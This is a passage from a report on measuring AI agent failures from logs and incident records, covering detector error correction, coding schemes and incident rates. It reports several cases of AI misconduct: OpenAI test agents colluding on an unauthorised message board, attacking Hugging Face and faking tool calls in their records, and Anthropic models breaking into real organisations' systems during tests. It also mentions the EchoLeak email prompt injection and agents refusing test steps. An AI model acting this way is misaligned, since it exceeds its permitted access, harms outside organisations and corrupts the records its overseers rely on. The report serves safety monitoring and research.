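Pan and colleagues recommend several of the measures in the first group for monitoring agents, including the time to detect and contain a problem and the share of unsafe actions that safeguards block before they take effect. A developer can calculate these without an exact count of sessions, because they are based only on the failures or unsafe actions it has identified. But poor detection can make the results look better. In a hypothetical case, safeguards block 90 unsafe actions and staff find ten that got through, so the measured share blocked is 90%. If another 50 got through unnoticed, the true share is 60%.

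Records can answer a before-and-after question when the exposure is known, as miles driven are in the disengagement data. Pan and colleagues fitted a trend in disengagements per mile for each company from December 2017 to November 2019. The rate fell at Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat at Zoox. At Waymo it seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for disengagements clustering more than chance would predict. Even a clear decline in disengagements doesn't establish that the cars crashed less.

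Questions about harm are more difficult because they involve both how often something goes wrong and how bad it is. Pan and colleagues write the risk as

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where the first term is the probability that the system breaks a rule and the second is the average severity when it does. Logs are good evidence for the first term. For the second, the team depends on complaints and support records, and the average may be misleading even if those are complete. Most failures by agents do little harm and a few do a great deal, so one quarter's average depends heavily on whether one of the few happened in that quarter.

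Total harm is in the second group, although the logs don't record all of it. If the agent leaks passwords and a stranger loses money a year later, nothing in the session record connects the loss to the leak. A team can estimate a range for the total by assuming, for instance, that sessions without logs resemble the others, but it can't check that assumption from the logs.

Records play a supporting role in judgements about catastrophic risk. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophic outcome was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A few weeks without major incidents can put an upper limit on the estimated rate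 of such failures in similar use, but they provide little evidence about situations that never came up.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses logs to reconstruct what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August. Almost all the data they reviewed date from 7 July or later, and the period they examined ended on 13 July.

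OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These numbers were not obvious from the raw data. OpenAI's copy of the board had about 20 million files and directories. The agents had marked about 1.2 million of these entries as messages, but most were fragments of larger files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some entries they could not classify.

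OpenAI gave the investigators the 1.2 million entries and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, but they could request more data and received it several times. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this work without OpenAI's help, which illustrates the tension between access and independence that Lin and colleagues describe.

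The choice of transcripts limited what the investigators could infer. On the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Investigators can use such a selection to trace how an attack unfolded, but not to estimate what share of agents took part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. To test how complete their material was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, though the material covered only a little over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps. Any team that holds two separate records of the same activity can make a similar check.

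The records had false entries as well as missing pieces. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. For agents this skilled, the capture check has to cover the possibility that the agent altered the record.

There was too much material for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and the investigators say they could not rule out that it misled them.

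The agreement with OpenAI excluded several larger questions, which remained open. Other records might answer some of them, such as how deeply the agents compromised the systems they entered and how well the safeguards worked. No log of this incident could establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. How training produced the behaviour was also out of scope. The Decoder reported that METR estimated an investigation including such causes could take weeks or months.

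The counts do not provide a failure rate for OpenAI's agents. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, but the board's users were a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands of agents launched. The 700 attackers were also not independent, because agents gave each other tasks and recruited each other, so the attack could be counted as 700 failures or as one. The test conditions were unusual too, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

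### Anthropic's search of its evaluation runs

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts of its hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

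The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The earliest incident was in April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar noted that it had gone undetected for roughly three months and doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

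The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. In a September follow-up, Anthropic explained that the search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and had overlooked a set of them that contained this incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, so the longest delay before detection was about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

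The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose weeks without major incidents had reassured METR in March. It happened in a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR. But it shows that a period can look free of incidents because nobody has searched the right records. Even a complete search of a developer's own records can miss incidents recorded elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August from its own tests of an Anthropic model.

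Dividing these numbers does not give a useful failure rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and the seven runs now known, out of 481 million transcripts, are about one in 69 million. But the larger total includes training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A useful rate would count only the runs in which a model had a hacking task and, by mistake, an open internet connection. Anthropic's July account does not include that number, and the rate in those runs could be far higher than either figure above.

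Anthropic also misread the records on why the models had acted as they did. In July it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. This was a construct mismatch, because Anthropic had treated what the models wrote about their beliefs in the transcripts as a record of the beliefs themselves.

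The existing records also could not support a reliable comparison between models. In July Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped after realising that its target was real, but it warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. When researchers later restarted that model from points in the original transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. The records did not show different models facing the same task, so the researchers built a simulated version of one incident and gave it to several models. Claude Mythos 5, which had caused that incident, took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

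### What incident narratives are good for

Anthropic had the transcripts of its incidents for months but searched them only after reading about OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure helped by showing that a certain kind of failure was possible, not by giving a failure rate. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. For example, one case of a coding agent wiping a live database would prove that coding agents can do so.

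A narrative can also suggest causes, because it describes what happened before the failure. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner, and in all four a configuration error had left the internet connection open. Anyone trying to prevent another incident would start with how that partner's tests are configured. Judging whether those tests are riskier than others would require knowing how many runs each partner supplied. It is harder to explain why the models continued. Anthropic examined its training data and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the most serious case.

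Neither incident narratives nor public databases can show how often incidents happen, because they lack exposure data (how much a system was used) and people choose which incidents to report. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports that lack exposure data only to classify causes. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, caution that finding no matching incident in the AI Incident Database is not evidence that a product carries no risk.

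Even the number of narratives is unstable. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, groups the breaches at three organisations and dates them from April to July. Anthropic now counts four incidents in seven runs, beginning in January. An analyst could therefore record one, three, four or seven events. Anthropic's incidents came to light between July and September because the company had started looking, so a chart of incidents by publication date would show a sudden rise in the summer that is a poor guide to when the failures occurred.

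To learn from narratives, a developer first has to find the relevant ones. Kornilova and colleagues say that searching by product name works badly, because incidents involving a widely used model come from many unrelated applications, while a relevant incident may involve a different model. Their method uses a language model to write a short statement of intended use for each incident and each of a company's products, then matches the statements by similarity of meaning. Reports usually describe the failure but not what the system was for, so the language model has to infer the purpose and can get it wrong. The coding agent's developer could define each failure it finds this way as an event and look for it in the quarter's logs, for which it knows the number of sessions.

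## Turning logs and incident reports into countable events

The safety team has logs from 1,600,000 of the invented coding agent's sessions, but no field shows whether a session contained a failure. Reading them all would take years, so the team uses a detector to flag suspicious sessions and checks a sample of the results by hand. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures, and the final count depends heavily on how well the team has measured the detector's errors. Incident reports are few enough to read, but several may describe the same event, and many leave out the cause.

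### From a question to a detector

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines current practice into one procedure. Dubois and Zorer work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The analyst defines the purpose, prepares a database of logs, explores it, refines the question, builds a detector (called a scanner), validates it and uses the results. The procedure assumes that the logs already exist, so it suits a retrospective assessment, although the paper's worked example comes from testing rather than deployment.

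In that example, agents had done unexpectedly badly on hacking exercises, and the researchers wanted to know whether the test itself had gone wrong. They built a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models, leaving out empty and incomplete runs. A safety team should be careful about excluding such runs, since a coding session may have stopped halfway because the agent deleted something it needed.

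The researchers then read some low-scoring transcripts and noticed that the agent sometimes declined to take a key step, often describing it as too dangerous. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. The researchers therefore narrowed their question to whether refusals were causing the failures, and wrote instructions for a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories:

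- no refusal;
- partial refusal, in which the agent objects but still makes real progress;
- indirect refusal, in which it avoids the task without saying so;
- critical refusal, in which it never attempts the task.

The language model had to read whole transcripts, because an agent can refuse at first and comply later.

The coding agent's team would go through the same stages to find out how often the agent destroys data without authorisation. By reading some sessions, the team would probably learn that the agent deletes files all the time, mostly temporary ones it has just created, and that it can also destroy data by overwriting a file or emptying a database table. A search for deletion commands would therefore flag thousands of harmless sessions and miss some harmful ones. A better detector would use a language model or a person to compare each destructive command with the user's instructions.

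Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a varied set of transcripts at this stage, including long and short ones, some with error messages, and extra examples of rare but important categories. Such a sample helps the analyst learn what failures look like, but it cannot give a failure rate directly because the analyst has deliberately over-represented unusual cases.

Language models make several kinds of mistakes as detectors. In the refusal study, the model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, until the researchers clearly marked the start and end of the transcript in the prompt. Models also report content that isn't in the transcript, so it helps to require them to cite the relevant passage. They can overlook details in the middle of long texts, and some favour outputs from models like themselves, which can bias the results if a developer uses its own model to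 judge its own agent. The detector needs to be validated again when its model or instructions change.

To validate the detector, the analyst compares its results with human labels on a sample that covers every category, including sessions it did not flag. Ideally, the labellers don't know the detector's results. In the refusal study, one researcher labelled the transcripts, and the detector's four-way labels matched the researcher's on 99.0% of 400 samples. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity), was 0.998 out of 1.

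These results are excellent for a behaviour that turns up fairly often, but they would not be enough for the coding agent. A detector that wrongly flags one in 500 harmless sessions would produce, on average, fewer than one false alarm in 400 samples, but about 3,200 in the quarter's logs. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation sample as an open question.

### A developer's study of real conversations

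Privacy makes validation harder when the logs come from customers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conversations with Anthropic's Claude had "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. The sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study measured potential rather than actual distortion because a transcript rarely shows the user's values or what the user did afterwards.

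Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. A severe distortion of reality, for example, means that the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. Opus also wrote a short description of the behaviour in each relevant conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone, so the researchers could study patterns without reading the conversations.

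The most common type of severe potential was for distorting reality, found in 0.076% of conversations. Rates varied widely by subject, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, so a developer that relied on thumbs-down clicks would miss many of them.

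In validation, the first model kept almost 90% of the conversations that it should have kept. If it lost severe cases at the same rate as others, the 0.076% should be about 0.084%. Wrongly rating conversations as severe could distort the figure more. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can cause a moderate case to be counted as severe. If Opus made this mistake in one conversation in 1,300, that would be enough to produce the entire 0.076%. The study's confidence intervals reflect the size of the sample, not rating errors. The figure is therefore good evidence that severe cases are uncommon, but weaker evidence of their exact rate.

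Clio's privacy protection is also open to dispute. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, which Anthropic has since opened to some outside researchers in a pilot. Testers Anthropic brought in for a privacy audit reported that they could not identify any users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that the audit doesn't rule out an attack in which someone plants conversations designed to draw other people's information into the published summaries.

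### How detector errors distort a rare count

A detector flags two groups of sessions: true failures that it recognises and harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. If p is the share of sessions that contain a true failure, then

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

The team knows the flagged share and wants p. Rearranging gives

p = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

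The numerator removes the flags that harmless sessions would produce anyway. The denominator adds back the failures that the detector missed.

In the invented example, the detector flags 4,800 of the 1,600,000 readable sessions, or 0.3%. Its sensitivity is 0.80 and its false positive rate is 0.20%. The formula gives p = (0.003 − 0.002) / (0.80 − 0.002), or about 0.125%, which is about 2,005 sessions. The detector caught about 1,604 of these and missed about 401. The other 3,196 flags are false alarms, so only about a third of the flags are correct. There are this many false alarms because the 0.20% false positive rate applies to nearly 1.6 million harmless sessions.

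The result changes sharply with small changes in that rate (all figures invented, with sensitivity fixed at 0.80):

| False positive rate | Estimated true failures | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,000 | 100% |
| 0.10% | 4,005 | 67% |
| 0.20% | 2,005 | 33% |
| 0.25% | 1,003 | 17% |
| 0.30% | 0 | 0% |

If the false-alarm rate is 0.25% instead of 0.20%, the estimated number of failures halves. At 0.30%, false alarms alone would explain every flag. Above that, the formula gives a negative number of failures, so either the team has mismeasured an input or chance has lowered the flagged share.

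Sensitivity affects this estimate less than the false positive rate does. With the false positive rate held at 0.20%, the estimate rises from 2,005 to about 2,680 if sensitivity is 0.60 instead of 0.80, and falls to about 1,780 if sensitivity is 0.90. Sensitivity matters relatively more for common failures, because there are fewer harmless sessions to produce false alarms and more true failures to miss.

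The correction works only if both error rates apply to the sessions being counted. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much error rates can vary. The Microsoft team built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging a user to replace human relationships. In their best detector, a language model checked whatever a lightweight classifier flagged. About 97% of the detector's flags were right in one small public set of conversations. In excerpts from a companion app that users had posted online, the estimate was 76%, with a wide margin of error.

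The rate of harmful behaviour that a developer reports also depends largely on which detector it uses. On the same 6,237 chatbot responses, the combined detector flagged 14.9%, the language model alone 21.5%, and the classifier alone 37.8%. In the companion-app excerpts, the language model flagged many responses for claiming to have a body, and most of those contained role-play directions between asterisks. Akpinar and colleagues could not say whether the language model was right to count them. The answer depends on how the behaviour is defined, which has to be settled before anyone can calculate an error rate.

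### How human review narrows the estimate

Measuring the false positive rate by running the detector on sessions that people have confirmed as harmless takes an enormous amount of reading when failures are rare. For the coding agent's detector, even 10,000 harmless sessions are too few to give a useful estimate of the number of failures. The detector would flag about 20 of them, but chance could easily make it anywhere from 11 to 29, and the corresponding estimates run from about 3,800 failures down to 200.

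Reviewing 300 flagged sessions gives the team more information than reviewing 10,000 harmless ones, because all the false alarms are among the flagged sessions. Suppose the team picks 300 of the 4,800 flagged sessions at random, and reviewers confirm 100 as failures. About a third of all flags, or 1,600, are then real, with a 95% range of roughly 1,340 to 1,860. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives about 2,000 failures, with a range of 1,680 to 2,320. The team could also review all 4,800 flagged sessions, which would take 800 hours at ten minutes each.

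This range assumes that the detector's sensitivity is known. The team cannot estimate sensitivity from flagged sessions alone, because these exclude the failures the detector missed. Where Akpinar and colleagues labelled only the flagged responses, they could not estimate either sensitivity or how common the behaviours were. The team therefore also has to read sessions that the detector did not flag.

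Several recent studies have checked both the records a model selected and a sample of those it rejected. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) tested a model used to find substance problems in child welfare records. A reviewer checked 700 records that the model had assigned to particular substances and 100 in which it had found no substance problem. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used a language model to find mental health conversations in a larger collection. Three clinicians then reviewed the selected conversations mixed with 150 rejected ones, without knowing which were which. If the clinicians judged more than 5% of the rejected ones relevant, the researchers searched all the rejected conversations again with broader instructions.

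Samples of this size work when the target is fairly common. The coding agent's detector missed about one failure per 4,000 unflagged sessions, so a sample of 150 would almost certainly contain no missed failures. The team would have to read about 40,000 unflagged sessions to find about ten.

The team can reduce the work by searching where missed failures are most likely. Suppose only a tenth of the unflagged sessions include a command that could delete or overwrite a file. If the logs record every such command, all the missed failures must be in that tenth, and the team can expect to find ten by reading 4,000 of those sessions. When it combines samples from different groups, it must weight each result by the size of its group. A failure found in a sample of one session in 40 counts as 40 failures, while one found in a group that the team read completely counts as one.

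Another way to estimate sensitivity is to run the detector on failures found by other means, such as customer complaints. If it flags 80 of 100, its sensitivity on those cases is 0.80. But customers complain about failures they notice, which may also be the easiest for a detector to recognise, so its sensitivity across all failures could be lower. The team could also write artificial sessions containing failures to test the detector on. This avoids exposing customers' data to reviewers, but real failures may look different from invented ones.

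Human labels can be wrong too. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) compared a classifier's labels with a person's on 98 model outputs. The annotator saw at most the first 2,400 characters of each output, and in one case the decisive passage began at character 2,585. When the researchers showed the annotator the relevant passages from 13 outputs on which the annotator and classifier had disagreed, the annotator changed ten labels, all in the classifier's favour. Agreement could only rise, because the researchers rechecked only disagreements and left cases where both were wrong uncorrected. The researchers acknowledge that the improved agreement isn't a fair measure of reliability. The coding agent's team should also recheck some agreements and show reviewers whole sessions.

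### Coding schemes for incident reports

An incident report already describes something that went wrong, so the main task is to sort it consistently. Analysts do this by coding, which means assigning each report labels from a fixed list so that others can count and compare the reports.

The AI Incident Database classifies incidents using two complementary schemes. The CSET taxonomy, named after Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers the harm and its setting, including the type and severity of the harm, how it was distributed among groups, and the system's owner and sector. It has only a few broad categories for technical causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced the GMF scheme to fill that gap. GMF stands for goals (what the system was for), methods (how it worked) and failures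 (the technical reasons it went wrong).

Outsiders seldom know the technical cause of an incident, so annotators using GMF infer it from what is known. For an incident involving a translation system, for example, the system's goal is obvious from the news report. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, considers which methods such systems normally use, and infers a likely cause. Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. They marked 51% of the labels on the first 41 incidents "potential".

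Anyone counting GMF labels needs to keep known causes separate from potential ones. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "generalization failure", in which a system performs poorly in conditions unlike those it learned from, as a known cause of 68 incidents and a potential cause of 24. Adding the two numbers would treat educated guesses as findings. Annotators also consult earlier labels when they choose new ones, so a mistaken guess about one translation system can be repeated for the next, and the repeated mistake can look like a pattern.

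For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues coded 499 public incidents by hand. Li and Bickersteth practised together on a random tenth, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. Discussion can correct careless errors, but the final labels don't show how often the coders disagreed. A developer should therefore record agreement before the discussion, since frequent disagreement suggests that the categories are unclear.

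When it was unclear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and they coded the event as though the decision had been wrong and the owner had suffered badly. This rule is consistent and suits a study of what could go wrong. It would exaggerate the harm in a count of actual losses, so a safety team making such a count should label unclear cases "unknown".

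### Classification by language models and severity ratings

Coding by hand is slow, and language models can do much of it. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used Claude to classify the whole AI Incident Database. In one request, Claude summarised an incident, identified the harms and assigned risk categories. In a separate request, it rated the severity of the harm in ten categories based on the CSET taxonomy, such as physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy. The second request included only structured facts about the harm, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings.

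In spot checks, the language model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of the incidents, and by much more for some others. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on wording than in those based on numbers. Mylius calls the work a proof of concept and its trends illustrative. Such spot checks also don't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first more often than the language model did.

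Rating errors distort counts of the most serious categories in the same way as detector errors. Suppose that 1,000 failures of the coding agent include 20 permanent losses of data, and that a rater confuses permanent and recoverable losses 5% of the time in either direction. The rater correctly labels 19 of the permanent losses but also labels 49 recoverable ones as permanent, so the report shows 68 permanent losses, more than three times the true number. People should therefore check every case in the top category, which usually contains few enough cases to make this practical.

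Severity also depends on facts outside the record. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Past treatment with bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, may not matter until the patient needs an operation, when high levels of oxygen can cause fatal lung damage. Similarly, the harm from deleting a customer's folder depends on whether they have a copy. Clegg and colleagues cite studies in which language models were unreliable judges of specialist material, and they propose sending critical cases to a person when several automated judges disagree. This catches cases that confuse the judges, but it doesn't help when they all lack the same fact, such as whether a backup existed.

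The coding agent's team rates severity by whether the customer recovered all, some or none of the data, so it needs a fourth rating for "not known". It should report the number of failures with each rating and avoid averaging the ratings, because there is no evidence that the difference between full and partial recovery is as large as the difference between partial recovery and none.

### Duplicates and reports that cover many cases

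One lost directory can produce a flagged session, an angry email, a support ticket and an internal report, and a team that counts records will count four failures. Conversely, one internal report may describe a single fault that affected 30 sessions, and the team will count it only once. Public databases have both problems, and merging two of them also creates duplicates, because the same incident appears in each under different titles.

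The remedy is to choose one unit and convert everything to it. For a rate per session, the unit is a session with at least one confirmed failure. The team gives each such session a number and links every complaint, ticket and report about the session to that number. It also records the fault behind each failure, so that it can count distinct faults. Reports that the team cannot link to a session go on a separate list. They are evidence of failures, but some may describe sessions already counted, and others may concern sessions whose logs the developer did not keep.

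Linking a complaint to its log is easy if the complaint includes an identifier. OpenAI's feedback form, for example, can include the conversation ID, which staff can use to find the log. Without an identifier, the team has to match on the account, time and description. A matching rule that is too loose merges separate failures at the same customer, while one that is too strict leaves duplicates. A reviewer can look for both errors by checking a sample of merged and unmerged pairs, much as they would to test a detector.

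Some harm doesn't divide into events. Li and colleagues note that the databases they used treat an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years rarely appear in them. A team that counts only dated events will miss these harms too.

### What to keep so that causes can be coded

To decide what to repair, a developer needs to know what caused the failures as well as how many occurred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that investigators use in fields such as aviation, and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors belong to the agent itself and include its training data and feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as a vague request, excessive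 permissions or a malicious instruction in a web page. Cognitive errors are visible breakdowns in what the agent observed, understood, decided or carried out. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

A single deletion by the coding agent could involve all three. A user asks it to "clean up the project" (a vague task), the scaffolding cuts off a warning that a folder has no backup (a system factor), and the agent treats the folder as temporary (an error of understanding). Each cause suggests a different repair, and the analyst needs different records to confirm each one. Ezell and colleagues set out which information helps to identify which kind of cause, and they separate what belongs in the incident report from what the developer should keep for investigators:

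| Information | Causes it helps identify | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request and material from outside, such as web pages | Contextual | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full text |
| The agent's written reasoning, actions and outputs | All three | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full record with times, session number and version |
| Inputs and outputs of the scaffolding | System | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full record for each component |
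| Model and system documentation | System | Exact version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documents | Training details and a log of changes |
| Tools | Contextual | Name, version and what the tool allows | Each call, result and error, and the tool's state before and after |

The last row matters most for the coding agent, because its trajectories usually don't show what a deleted folder contained. Investigators who want to rerun the session to test a suspected cause need the same model version, settings and environment.

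Reasoning text is useful because it can contain an explicit false assumption, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match how the model reached its decision. An analyst can borrow GMF's "potential" label for causes supported only by the agent's own account.

The EchoLeak case shows how much an outsider can learn about an incident without these records. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues established that the scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious input and that Copilot had access to the inbox. They could not tell whether the model had failed to identify the instructions as hostile or had identified them and followed them anyway. They would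 need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to find out, and documentation of the defences before and after the fix to check whether it worked.

Keeping all logs forever would be expensive and would endanger users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a limited default period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and keeping logs longer from the start where failures are more likely or more serious. For the coding agent, that could mean keeping logs longer for sessions in which it had permission to change a live database. The developer has to set this rule before failures happen, because a customer may take months to discover that a file is missing.

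## From counts to rates

Suppose that customers of the invented coding agent send 100 complaints about lost data in one quarter and 200 in the next. The agent may have become more dangerous, customers may have used it twice as much, or a new complaint button may have made problems easier to report. The count alone cannot separate these explanations, because

recorded count = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share of failures recorded.

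If any one of the three doubles while the others stay the same, the count doubles. Changes can also cancel out. If use doubles and the failure rate halves, the count does not change, even though the agent has become much safer.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, based on public records, for separating use from harm. The method borrows from epidemiology, where researchers also work with populations of unknown size and incomplete reports. One of the paper's cases shows how a count can mislead. In data that Verizon collects from investigators, insurers and police, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole finance and insurance sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The paper attributes the fall to noise and to changes in who contributed data,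 not to fewer attacks.

Comparing two periods removes some reporting errors. If a database contains 5% of cases in both years, the 5% cancels when an analyst divides one year's count by the other's. This works only if the share stays constant, which is doubtful for any harm that becomes a news topic between the two years.

### The SORT question and the evidence tiers

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question in a fixed form called SORT. It names the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to harm), the risk event (what the analyst counts) and the timeframe. The question reads "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the coding agent, it could be "Among sessions in which the agent can write to a customer's files, in how many per quarter does it destroy data without authorisation?" Like the evaluation contract, the form requires analysts to state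 choices that they might otherwise leave vague.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Method | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file with a regulator |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Census data on age multiplied by survey data on exposure to scams |
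| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstain | The experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they cannot agree |

A failure rate is only as reliable as the weaker of its two estimates, so an exact count of failures does not help much if the exposure is a guess. Public incident databases give a minimum for harm, since the true number of cases can't be lower than the number documented. To find that minimum, a language model compares each database entry with the question and estimates how many cases the entry covers.

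### Four trajectories

The class depends on whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the current approach | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

If the analyst cannot establish either trend, the question is Unclassifiable. Two of the paper's worked cases, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and investment scams that use deepfakes, are Unclassifiable mainly because attackers don't report how often they try. A coding-agent developer whose logs showed only successful attacks would have the same problem working out how often hidden instructions in web pages succeed in hijacking the agent.

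A class does not show the amount of harm. A harm can be classed as "mitigating" even if it is large and growing, as long as use grows faster. The comparison also uses only two totals, so it misses a sharp rise that reverses within one period.

### The self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues mainly study conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and compare 2024 with 2025.

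The incident databases are little help. In the AI Incident Database, the language model found two matching entries covering two cases for 2024, and 12 entries covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases for 2025. Almost all of the increase comes from two entries that each summarise many cases, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing summaries and duplicates, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one case of suicide for 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for 2025.

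They found no source that counts the relevant conversations directly, so they built a tier 2 estimate in four steps:

1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the months between.
2. They scaled these up to all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and took 18% as the US share. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
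3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They assumed that 60% of the responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million undesired conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Undesired conversations rose by two-thirds while relevant conversations tripled, so the undesired share fell from about 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify the case as Mitigating with medium confidence.

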